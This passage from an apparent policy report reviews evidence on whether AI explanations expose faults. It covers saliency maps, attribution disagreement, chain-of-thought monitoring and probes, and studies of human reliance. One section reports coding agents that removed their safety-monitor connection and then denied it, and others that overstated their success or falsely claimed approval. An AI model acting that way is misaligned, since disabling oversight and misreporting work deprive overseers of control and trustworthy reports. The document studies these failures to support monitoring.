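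Researchers still use the test. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, includes it along with several later refinements. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) uses a version that randomises ten layers, and its main result is that larger models don't reliably get better explanations. Passing the test doesn't show that a map is correct, because a map could change completely when the weights change and still be wrong about both networks.

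### Methods that disagree about the same case

Someone who distrusts one explanation method might run several and look for agreement, as many practitioners do. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. One recalled a loan refusal for which one explanation showed a past bankruptcy counting against the applicant and another showed it counting in the applicant's favour.

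The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. For a model that sorts news articles by topic, they took the 11 words each method ranked highest. For most pairs of methods, fewer than one in ten of these words appeared in the same position on both lists. For images, LIME and SHAP agreed well on large patches (a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement). But for single pixels, the correlation between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of many noisy copies of an image, was 0.001.

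One dataset had only seven inputs, and the researchers compared the five inputs that each method ranked highest. Any two lists of five drawn from seven inputs must share at least three, and random lists would share 3.6 on average, so a high overlap on this dataset is weak evidence that two methods agree.

Krishna and colleagues showed about two dozen researchers and data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86 per cent of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know what to do.

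Later work better explains why methods disagree. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, point out that each method depends on choices about what to compare a case with and how to fill in missing inputs, and that its results can be interpreted only in light of those choices. *GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreement to how methods treat missing inputs and inputs that act together, and looks for kinds of cases in which the methods agree. Two conflicting explanations may therefore both be correct because they answer different questions, as when the two versions of SHAP described earlier give income different shares.

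That makes the 2022 result much less worrying, but it doesn't help a loan officer who has two lists of reasons and doesn't know which question each one answers. Agreement between methods is also weaker evidence than it seems, because two methods that share an unsuitable reference group can make the same mistake. Krishna and colleagues cite evidence that an interested party can shape explanations, so a bank should be wary of relying only on a vendor's.

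### Models that agree on the answer and differ in their reasons

Explanations can also differ because the models differ. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared pairs of models that gave the same prediction for the same case, across 20 datasets. In 76.8 per cent of the pairs, the two models' three most important inputs were not all the same, and in 8 per cent none of the three matched.

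*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no method of ranking closely correlated inputs by their importance to a model can be faithful to the model, stable under retraining and complete all at once. Suppose income and the ratio of debt to income are closely correlated, so that a model can rely mainly on either. One training run produces a model that relies more on income, and another an equally accurate model that relies more on the debt ratio. A ranking that is faithful to each model has to reverse between them. A ranking that stays the same is unfaithful to one of them, and a ranking that ties the two inputs is incomplete. In a survey of 77 public datasets, 68 per cent showed unstable rankings.

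To get a stable ranking of inputs, Caraker and colleagues propose averaging each input's SHAP importance over 25 or more models. This suits a bank that wants to know which inputs generally matter in its data. But a monitor is responsible for the one model in use, and if that model happens to rely on the debt ratio, an average over 25 models will obscure that reliance. Differences in ranking between models are also worth knowing about when comparing a retrained model with its predecessor.

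### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

DeGrave and colleagues had reason to suspect a shortcut, since their images came from different sources and their models did badly elsewhere. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied cases where no one has such a suspicion. They planted shortcuts in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs. The shortcuts were a hospital tag, a striped pattern and a slight blur in the background. A model counted as relying on a shortcut if adding it to an image changed the model's answer to the category linked to that shortcut more than 85 per cent of the time. For the comparison models, which did not rely on the shortcuts, the figure was below 10 per cent.

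When the researchers knew about the tag and chose images that contained it, saliency maps usually highlighted it, but even then the maps did poorly with the blur. They also raised false alarms. On hand X-rays with a tag, maps of sound models were moderately similar (0.46 to 0.61, where 1 means identical) to a map that highlights only the tag. A monitor who looks for a tag may therefore see it highlighted whether or not the model uses it.

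The team also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, how strongly they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). People who saw only the predictions gave the faulty models a median of 4. People who also saw explanations, but had no warning about shortcuts, gave them a median of 3. The explanations lowered people's confidence, but only to the middle of the scale. Among the groups that were warned, only one gave a lower median, a 2. That group used a method that measures how much a model depends on a concept the user names.

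These failures occur partly because a map can highlight only what is in the image, so it cannot show that a model depends on tags when the tag is missing. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) reports this problem in a classifier that had learned to use a planted patch. When the classifier misclassified a picture of a sheep without the patch, Grad-CAM highlighted the sheep. The cause was in the training images, and finding it required a method that traces an error back to those images.

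*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues against the pessimistic conclusion, saying that some explanations do contain evidence of unknown shortcuts, which shows when someone compares explanations from models with and without the shortcut. The figures from Adebayo and colleagues are compatible with this. On hand X-rays without a tag, three of their four methods produced only weakly similar maps for faulty and sound models, with similarity scores of 0.35 to 0.39. But a hospital has no sound copy of its model for comparison, so its staff couldn't easily use this difference.

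A monitor may do better by examining many maps together. The *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes a method that clusters the maps of many images. Each cluster may correspond to a different way of reaching an answer. If all the maps in a cluster highlighted the bottom left corner, someone would look there even if nobody had thought of tags. According to the study, such audits have repeatedly found faults in accurate models. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) adds statistical tests that compare how different models rank image blocks across a whole dataset. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) objects that pooling maps assumes the shortcut stays in roughly the same place. That is reasonable for a hospital tag, but the position of snow behind a bear varies from image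 to image.

Faults with no location in the image, such as the blur, may be easier to find without explanations. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* trained detectors that each look for one kind of shortcut, then tested whether they could separate COVID-19 X-rays from others. The tests revealed sharpness and contrast shortcuts in one widely used public dataset and none in three that medical professionals had assembled. This method can check the data before anyone builds a diagnostic model, but it detects only the kinds of shortcut that someone has thought to look for.

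### The impossibility theorem for feature attribution

These results all come from particular models and images, so better methods might overcome them. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on SHAP, integrated gradients and any similar method. The limit concerns questions about what a model would do if one input changed, such as whether a higher income would lower an applicant's predicted risk. The theorem has three conditions.

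- The method is complete and linear. Complete means that the shares add up to the difference between this prediction and the average prediction for a reference group. Linear means that if a model merely adds up a separate score for each input, each input's share depends only on its own score.
- The input varies continuously, and the reference group includes some values outside the range that the question is about.
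- The model comes from a family flexible enough to take any shape inside that range and a simple bent shape outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

Under these conditions, no rule for interpreting the shares is guaranteed to do better than guessing. If a rule is guaranteed to flag at least 90 per cent of models that respond to an input, it cannot be guaranteed to clear more than 10 per cent of those that don't, and flagging 90 per cent of models at random would do as well.

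Two models predict default from income alone. Both give an applicant who earns £30,000 a risk of 20 per cent, and both average 20 per cent over the bank's reference group. The explanation's shares must add up to the difference between the applicant's risk and that average, so income gets a share of zero in both models. Between £25,000 and £35,000, however, the risk is flat in the first model and falls from 25 to 15 per cent in the second, so a pay rise within that range would help the applicant only under the second. The averages can still match because the models can differ at incomes far from the applicant's. The share mixes what the model does near this applicant with what it does elsewhere, and nobody can separate the two afterwards.

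The guarantee covers the worst case, and training might not produce the models that cause trouble. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested small networks on five tabular and three image datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods such as gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on images. The image test was severe because it covered single pixels, which rarely matter by themselves.

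The theorem has exceptions, since these methods work for a linear model and the gradient gives the right answer about a sufficiently small change. However, simple models can cause trouble too. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reports a separate impossibility result for very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs, but also shows that explanations can succeed if they assign a share to the group as a whole.

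Many questions can be answered without an explanation, by changing the input and running the model again, as a bank can do to check a counterfactual. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs a random search needs. Suppose the output can't change faster than the input when both are measured on a common scale, and the bank wants to know whether changing an input by up to 5 per cent can move the output by more than 1 per cent. For one input, five runs find such an effect at least 92 per cent of the time, with no false alarms. If ten inputs can change together, the search needs about 20,000 runs. That is still feasible for a credit model, but the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so the search soon becomes impossible for an image.

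The theorem also covers the kind of map that DeGrave and colleagues used, so their claim that such maps are provably guaranteed to mark the important pixels and no others is too strong for questions of this kind. Their conclusion about the side markers still holds because they swapped the markers and measured the result.

### Which faults explanations can expose, and to whom

Explanations expose faults most reliably when the model is interpretable and the fault contradicts what experts know. An expert doesn't need to suspect the fault in advance, but must read the whole model. A wrong rule that sounds sensible will probably go unnoticed. If the pneumonia model had exaggerated the danger of old age by half, few doctors would have objected, because the predicted risk would still have risen with age.

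A post-hoc explanation of an opaque model is better treated as a reason to investigate than as a conclusion. It can point a developer or monitor to a visible shortcut, especially when they already suspect one and have images that contain it. To check whether the model relies on the suspected feature, they then have to change it and see whether the output changes. A monitor who has thousands of explanation maps but no particular suspicion has some chance of finding a shortcut that recurs in the same place. The chance is poor if the shortcut is a blur or a difference in contrast, or if it is missing from the images under review.

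An operator is in the weakest position to find a model's faults from an explanation. A radiologist with one patient and one map cannot randomise the weights, cluster the maps or easily swap the markers, and can judge little except whether the map looks reasonable. The third premise is therefore true of some faults when a monitor has time to investigate them, but it has little support when an operator has to judge a single output.

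## Explanations of language models: written reasoning and internal signals

Most of the evidence so far concerns models that score records or label images. Banks, hospitals and armed forces now use language models to draft reports, summarise patients' notes and sort intelligence, and increasingly use them as agents. The third premise needs separate evidence for these models, because the usual explanation methods fit them poorly.

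### Why feature attribution fits poorly

SHAP divides a number, such as a 20-point rise in the risk of default, among a model's inputs. A language model produces text, so there is no single number to divide. Software can instead explain the probability of each word, given the words before it. But a 300-word summary of a patient's notes then needs 300 explanations, and a doctor can't learn from any of them why the summary leaves out an allergy.

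SHAP also has far more sets of inputs to sample with 20,000 words of notes than with a loan application, and each sample means running a large model again. These models also choose each word partly by a random draw, as Pérez-Cruz and colleagues explain, so the same notes can produce different summaries. An analyst who deletes a paragraph and gets a different summary has to run the model many times with and without it to learn whether the deletion made the difference.

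When an agent fails, the cause may lie many steps back. Say a bank's agent reads a misleading email at step 3 and makes a wrong payment at step 50. An attribution for the payment might give the most weight to a note the agent wrote at step 49. That would be correct, but it wouldn't lead the bank back to the email. To measure the email's effect, the bank would have to remove it and rerun every later step in a copy of its systems where no real money moves.

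This is more practical with whole documents than with words. If the agent had ten documents, the bank can leave out one at a time and see which omission prevents the wrong payment. This is a good way to investigate a known failure but is too slow to use on every case. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite Singapore's financial regulator, which observed a general lack of established methods for explaining the output of generative models.

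### Stated reasons, logs and measured causes

People use the word "explanation" for several other kinds of evidence about language models. Suppose a bank's language-model agent refuses a customer's refund and gives the stated reason that the claim arrived after the 60-day deadline. The bank's log of the agent's actions shows that it opened the customer's letter but never opened the refund policy. Staff then rerun the case many times with changes. The agent still refuses when the claim has an earlier date, but it usually pays when the angry language is removed from the letter, so the angry language is a measured cause of the refusal.

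The stated reason in this example would satisfy most readers and hide the fault. The log gives grounds for suspicion, but only the experiment identifies what went wrong. It therefore matters which of these the bank supplies when an examiner asks it to explain the refusal.

### How a monitor reads a chain of thought

The most widely used stated reason is the chain of thought, the text that a language model writes before its answer. It began as a way to get better answers by including worked examples of reasoning in the prompt. Developers now train "reasoning models" to write at length before they answer or act.

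*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by 41 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, describes how to use this text for safety. An automated monitor, usually a second language model, reads the chain of thought and flags anything suspicious. The developer can then block the action, substitute a safer one or have a person review it. Agents sometimes state the problem outright, as in one of the paper's examples, "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". In a log, that transfer might look like any other payment. Reviewers can also learn from the text that a model has recognised a test.

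A program can do far more of this reading than people can. According to *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks*, OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal coding agents reviews tens of millions of interactions.

Many researchers treat a model's chain of thought as an account of how the model works. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) found this in 16 of the 42 medical AI papers it sampled and 17 of the 27 papers on autonomous systems. It objects that the written reasoning often differs from the process that produced the answer.

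### Testing faithfulness with a planted hint

Testers can check whether a chain of thought is faithful by planting a cause for the model's answer and seeing whether the model mentions it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes a typical version of this test.

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Pick one of the other options at random. Ask again, adding a line to say that a Stanford professor thinks this option is correct.
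3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the professor's option.
4. Check whether the chain of thought mentions the professor's view as a reason.

If the model switched its answer because of the professor but wrote only about the subject matter, its reasoning is usually called unfaithful. *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* describes a similar test by Turpin and colleagues in 2023, which used sets of questions that differed in a feature that biased the answers but never appeared in the reasoning. Other researchers alter the reasoning itself. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes experiments on Claude models in which researchers cut the chain of thought short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it. If the answer stays the same through all these changes, the model probably didn't depend on the text.

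Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild*, also found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary prompts with nothing planted in them, at a fairly low rate. They expect even this rate to matter because agents work through long interactions. If the reasoning were unfaithful at 1 per cent of steps, independently, a task of 200 steps would have an 87 per cent chance of containing at least one unfaithful step. Reasoning models seem to be more faithful than others. *Lie to Me* cites a comparison in which three of them were substantially more faithful than their ordinary counterparts, but the comparison used only one kind of hint.

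The hint test can overcount unfaithful explanations because models answer partly at random, so some answers would have switched to the professor's option without the hint. If 200 answers in 1,000 move to that option when the hint is present, and 20 would have moved there anyway, then 20 of the cases counted as unfaithful may not have been caused by the hint. Searching the text for the word "professor" can also mislead, since a model may mention the hint without using it.

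*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* raises the more basic objection that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Any short account of a large calculation leaves things out, and what remains may still be true. This is a fair defence of the reasoning as a description, although the experiments used small models, and larger ones may behave differently. The defence is less useful for monitoring, because if a model gives three sound medical reasons for a diagnosis but doesn't mention that it was following the patient's own guess, it has left out the fault the doctor needed to know about.

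METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gave models questions that they could not feasibly answer without a clue, and checked whether an automated monitor could tell that a model had used one. When the model had to reason in writing to use the clue, the text almost always contained enough for the monitor to tell, according to METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025). In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, METR suggests treating the chain of thought as a scratchpad instead of a narrative. Its intermediate results can reveal what a model is doing, even if no sentence describes it.

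### Why written reasoning can be monitored

This broader property, called monitorability, is how well a monitor can draw conclusions about a model's behaviour from what it sees. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) notes that a chain of thought can be useful evidence even if it does not faithfully explain the answer. A model can also look faithful on a test but be hard to monitor because it leaves out key factors. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) therefore calls for evidence of each. The third premise depends more on monitorability than on faithfulness, because it requires only that explanations be true enough to expose faults.

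Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to expect a model's written reasoning to be useful to a monitor. The first is that a model has to write down intermediate results to do hard tasks. Nearly all leading language models are transformers, in which information passes through a fixed number of layers for each word. To carry a result from a late layer back to an early one, the model has to write it out and read it again, much as a person uses paper to multiply two long numbers. A long enough series of steps that depend on one another must therefore pass through the text. The second reason is that models tend to reason in writing even when they don't have to, though a monitor can rely less on this habit than on a necessity.

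Even the stronger reason has limits. The text might contain only some of the relevant reasoning, and it could drift into a form that people can't read. Korbak and colleagues also accept that some dangerous actions may need little reasoning. This matters a great deal for banks and hospitals, where a model's most likely failures include treating an angry customer worse or overlooking an allergy, neither of which takes long calculation. Written reasoning is better suited to exposing a plan with many steps, such as an elaborate way to cheat on a task.

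An alarming chain of thought is therefore much stronger evidence of misbehaviour than a reassuring one is of safety. Korbak and colleagues say that when a task doesn't require written reasoning, monitoring that reasoning can catch some misbehaviour but cannot provide strong evidence of safety.

The paper also describes monitorability as fragile. If developers reward a model for reasoning that looks good, the text may reflect the model's decisions less accurately. For example, if a hospital tuned a model to write reasoning its doctors liked, the reasoning could become more plausible but less faithful. New designs might also let models reason at length without writing anything. The paper recommends that developers measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them when training and releasing models.

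### Measurements since the position paper

The most common measure multiplies two rates. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) gives the formula as

score = true positive rate × true negative rate

The true positive rate is the share of cases with the property in question that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate is the share of cases without it that the monitor clears. A monitor that flags 80 per cent of bad runs and clears 90 per cent of good ones scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores zero, and one that guesses at random scores at most 0.25.

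The score doesn't depend on how common bad runs are, but the share of alarms that are real does. If 100 runs in 100,000 are bad, the monitor that scores 0.72 catches 80 of them and raises 9,990 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is real. Korbak and colleagues point out that such a monitor can still be useful if responding to an alarm takes little effort, such as having the model try the step again. It would be useless to a hospital where a doctor had to investigate each alarm.

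*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes an easier check, in which any capable language model rates written reasoning for legibility (whether a reader can follow it) and coverage (whether it includes the steps needed to reach the answer). Developers could use these ratings to notice if a model's reasoning is becoming less legible or less complete, but legible, complete reasoning can still be a false account of what the model did.

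The most detailed recent results come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026). OpenAI had Astra perform tasks while another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, monitored it by answering questions about what it had done. In some tests, OpenAI planted a hint and the monitor judged whether it had influenced Astra's answer. In others, the monitor judged which steps Astra had used to solve a problem, or whether its output had a particular property, such as cheating on a coding task. The monitor saw only Astra's chain of thought, only its actions and outputs, or everything.

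Monitors that could read the chain of thought did substantially better than those that saw only actions, which is good evidence that the text gives monitors useful information that a log of actions lacks. But Astra's chain of thought was less informative than GPT-5.6 Sol's at most lengths, mainly because Astra wrote less and sometimes almost nothing. In several tests, the gap largely closed when both models wrote at length.

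In a set of health questions about the influence of a patient's opinion, the opinion shifted Astra's answers, but Astra's reasoning gave grounds that looked independent of it. Astra's final answers cited the opinion more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did, so a monitor that read only the reasoning would have missed some of the best evidence. The shift was in the overall distribution of answers, which makes it hard to detect in any one case. A hospital could look for it by asking the same questions many times with and without the opinion.

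OpenAI also found that Astra could do far more tasks without written reasoning than earlier models could. OpenAI cites work by the UK AI Security Institute suggesting that the length of tasks models can complete this way may have grown about tenfold. This weakens the argument that hard tasks force a model to write down its reasoning, because fewer tasks are now hard enough to require it.

In November, Pachocki and colleagues (2026), also at OpenAI, reported in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that models get better at working without written reasoning as their basic ability to predict text improves, and that some design changes have the same effect. They used the ability to work without written reasoning, along with one other ability, as imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, and concluded that more capable models will become harder to monitor through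 their reasoning. A bank that shows a monitor works on this year's model should therefore not assume it will work on next year's.

### Checking an agent's account against its log

Agents also report on their work after they finish it, and these reports can be false. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), an ABC News story from October, describes an OpenAI agent that was migrating a program to match a reference version. The agent removed the program's connection to a safety monitor, then told the user that it hadn't. The user would have had to check a record of the code changes to learn what the agent had done.

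*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found that the agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2 per cent of them. Some agents falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work. Newer models don't necessarily report more accurately. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that its November models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work.

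Institutions can check many of these claims against a log with little effort. If an agent reports that it checked a patient's allergies before drafting a prescription, the hospital's records system can show whether the agent opened the allergy list. The check is sound only if separate software writes the log and the agent cannot edit it. Institutions can automate the check by requiring a matching log entry for every step that an agent reports as completed.

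But a log records only actions, not what led to them. An agent may open the allergy list and then ignore it. The OpenAI card notes that honest mistakes can be hard to tell from deliberate misbehaviour when a monitor sees only actions. The hospital can test whether the allergy list affects the prescription by adding an allergy to a test record and checking the draft prescription for changes.

OpenAI plans broadly similar experiments on its own agents. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026), the company did not yet have a satisfying explanation for the agents' behaviour. It intended to rerun agents many times from the same point, compare them on paired tests and examine the models' internal activity.

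### Attribution graphs and probes

While a language model runs, each layer produces thousands of numbers called activations. These are part of the calculation, so they don't depend on what the model writes about its reasons, but someone still has to interpret them.

An attribution graph shows part of how a language model gets from one prompt to one answer. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues mention the graphs that Ameisen and colleagues made in 2025 for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. Each point in the graph stands for a pattern of activity that researchers can label, and each link shows how strongly one pattern contributes to another. If someone asks for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, for example, the graph might lead from Dallas to a pattern for Texas and then to Austin. Researchers can then suppress the Texas pattern, and if the answer changes, they know that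 the pattern was one of its causes.

Researchers build the graphs from a more readable approximation of the network, so whatever the approximation misses stays unexplained. Each graph also describes only a single response. If a bank's agents produced 10,000 responses a day and an analyst needed an hour to study each graph, the bank would need 1,250 analysts working eight-hour days. Korbak and colleagues judged in 2025 that turning this kind of research into reliable tools for overseeing agents would take further breakthroughs. For now, the graphs are better suited to a developer investigating one puzzling response.

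A probe is a small classifier that reads the activations and estimates whether some property is present. To build one for false statements, engineers might record the activations while a model writes 1,000 statements known to be true and 1,000 known to be false. They then fit the weights w and the constant b in

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the list of activations at one layer; w·h is the sum of those activations, each multiplied by its weight; and p is the estimated probability that the statement is false. The probe raises an alarm when p exceeds a threshold.

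A probe takes little computation to run, so it can check every response, but only for the property its makers chose. With 10,000 activations, a probe needs about 10,000 multiplications per word, while a model that uses 100 billion internal numbers for each word needs roughly ten million times as many. A second language model that reads everything therefore takes far more computation than a probe, and OpenAI describes the computation needed to monitor Astra's outside use as significant.

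It is harder to know what the probe has learned. Engineers usually have to produce false statements on purpose, for example by instructing a model to lie, and the activations may differ when a model makes a false claim unprompted. The probe can also learn a shortcut, such as the topic of the false statements in its training data. Even if the probe detects the right property, the model may not use that information in its answer. Researchers can test this by changing the activations along the direction that the probe measures and checking whether the output changes. Without evidence that the model uses the information, the probe is a detector that needs its own validation, and its alarms do not explain the model's behaviour.

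In September, OpenAI listed activation monitoring among the alternatives to chain-of-thought monitoring it was investigating. Banks and hospitals that rent a model from a developer usually cannot try this because they have no access to the activations, and they may not see the full chain of thought either. Apollo Research, which evaluated Astra before its release, had no access to the reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol and had to compare Astra with an older model. Korbak and colleagues declined to recommend that developers show the reasoning to all users, because fear of embarrassment might lead developers to train the reasoning to look safe. Most institutions can therefore best check an agent by keeping their own log and by changing part of a case and running it again.

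## Whether explanations help people catch errors

The fourth premise is that people who receive explanations catch more failures under working conditions. Even a faithful explanation can fail to help, because the reader may misunderstand it or assume the output is right because it comes with an explanation.

### Four outcomes

Overreliance means that an operator accepts a wrong output from a model, and underreliance means that the operator rejects a right one. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure both, describes appropriate reliance as the ability to tell right advice from wrong and to act accordingly.

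Suppose a model recommends whether to grant each of 1,000 loans and is right about 800. The table gives invented figures for loan officers who see only the recommendations and for those who also see explanations.

| Outcome | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right output accepted | 640 | 760 |
| Right output rejected (underreliance) | 160 | 40 |
| Wrong output rejected | 100 | 60 |
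| Wrong output accepted (overreliance) | 100 | 140 |
| Correct final decisions | 740 | 820 |

With explanations, the officers' accuracy rises from 74 to 82 per cent, above the model's own 80 per cent. But they now accept 140 wrong recommendations instead of 100, because they have become more willing to accept any recommendation. If accepting a wrong recommendation does ten times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the explanations have increased the total harm by about a quarter.

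Testing the premise therefore requires two rates. In the example, the share of wrong outputs that officers reject falls from 50 to 30 per cent, while the share of right outputs they keep rises from 80 to 95 per cent. The second rate is needed because an officer who rejected everything would catch every error but also lose every right output. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) counts only cases in which a person's own first answer differed from the AI's. Otherwise, someone who would have made the same mistake alone would appear to have deferred to the AI.

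Ratings of trust or confidence are a poor measure of whether explanations help people catch errors. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, had 27 people solve visual puzzles in three stages. Participants answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation, and could change their answer each time. Their accuracy rose from 37 to 50 per cent after they saw the AI's answer and was 49 per cent after the explanation. Their confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, barely changed after the AI's answer (3.66 to 3.61) but rose to 3.81 after the explanation.

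### The JAMA trial

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations help clinicians catch errors in a randomised trial published in the medical journal JAMA in 2023. The 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. In an online survey, they saw the symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-rays of real patients with acute respiratory failure, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung condition. According to The Hospitalist, a news publication for hospital doctors, participants judged two cases alone, then six with a model's ratings, and finally one with advice from a hypothetical colleague.

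Three of the six sets of ratings came from reasonably accurate models, and three came from models the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model gave any patient aged 80 or over a high likelihood of pneumonia. The researchers randomly assigned 231 clinicians to see only the ratings and 226 to see the ratings and a heat map over the X-ray.

Without AI, the clinicians were right 73 per cent of the time. The accurate models raised this by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and by 4.4 with them. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points without heat maps and by 9.1 with them. The heat maps therefore recovered about two of the 11 points lost (95 per cent confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). This interval is too wide to distinguish a modest benefit from none, but it is strong evidence that the heat maps did not restore all the lost accuracy. Most of the loss came from clinicians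 diagnosing diseases that patients did not have.

These explanations should have made the model's fault unusually easy to notice. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* explains that one model presented as a pneumonia detector was actually trained to predict age. Its heat maps highlighted features such as bone density and ignored the lungs. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected clinicians to notice. In the terms used earlier, the maps were implausible and exposed the fault. The same combination let researchers spot the asthma rule in a different pneumonia model, but they were examining the model rather than trying to diagnose a patient, as these clinicians were.

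The trial tested clinicians through a survey rather than at work on a ward. The participants were younger than average (the median age was 34), and people with more training in AI might have read the heat maps better. Each clinician also saw only three biased ratings, which gave them little chance to learn the model's pattern of errors. On the other hand, doctors on a busy ward may pay even less attention to a heat map than study volunteers do.

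### Explanations as a reason to agree

If an AI is much better than its users, anything that makes them defer to it will raise their accuracy. Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, avoided this problem by choosing tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. Around 100 online workers in each group judged whether 50 reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered 20 questions from a law-school admission test. The AI classified 84 per cent of the reviews correctly, and workers needed at least 90 per cent to earn an extra bonus, so nobody could earn it by copying the AI.

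Some workers saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 per cent of the time, people who saw the AI's confidence 89 per cent, and people who also saw the main reasons for its answer 88 per cent. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the tasks. On the beer reviews and the law questions, they made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and these effects offset each other in the average.

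On the reviews, explanations written by an expert did not help people significantly more than the AI's did. The researchers also showed people the case for the second-best answer whenever the AI was unsure. This made people agree with the AI less often in those cases, as intended, but did not improve their overall accuracy. One likely reason is that they still had to spot the mistakes the AI made confidently.

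Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, found the same pattern in November with a newer kind of system. Their 240 participants judged used-car prices with help from an AI that combined photographs with technical specifications. Explanations raised accuracy, but only by making people follow the advice more, whether it was right or wrong. Some participants could also see what the AI concluded from the photographs and from the specifications separately. When the two conclusions agreed, people followed the AI more, even though the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right 75 per cent of the time whether or not the conclusions agreed. When the conclusions disagreed, people behaved as if they had not seen the disagreement. A loan officer whom a bank shows several reasons for the same decision may likewise feel more certain without having any more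 evidence that the decision is right.

Specialists may do better. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, a 2025 study, tested 76 dermatologists. Their balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of melanomas found and the share of harmless lesions cleared, averaged 79.9 per cent with an AI's predictions and 82.7 per cent when they also had explanations. It improved for 34 dermatologists, worsened for 20 and stayed the same for 22. This is evidence that explanations can help experts make better diagnoses. But balanced accuracy doesn't separate cases where the AI was right from cases where it was wrong, so the improvement could come from catching more of its errors or from accepting more of its good advice.

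### Averages over many experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis in Nature Human Behaviour, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. It measured differences with Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference.

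That null result is weaker evidence against explanations than it looks, because the experiments mixed good explanations with bad ones and the meta-analysis measured overall performance. If an explanation makes people accept more right answers and more wrong ones, overall performance can stay the same, as it did for the beer reviews in Bansal's study.

The relative skill of the person and the AI mattered much more. In one experiment on recognising birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. In another with the same design, on detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust their own answer. If so, human reviewers add least where the model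 is better than they are, and that is also where institutions are most tempted to use it.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), an October update by the same three researchers, uses AI agents to search for new experiments on generative AI and extract the results. It covers 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People working with AI again did better on average than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two, people or AI, did better alone (g = −0.35), although fewer than a tenth of the results allow the second comparison.

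This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone (p = 0.002). The analysis is exploratory, and experiments that include explanations may differ from the rest in other ways. Explanations would also produce larger gains if they simply persuaded people to defer to a stronger AI. In the update, combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, so dividing the work may be more promising than having a person review every output.

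### When checking is easier than doing the task

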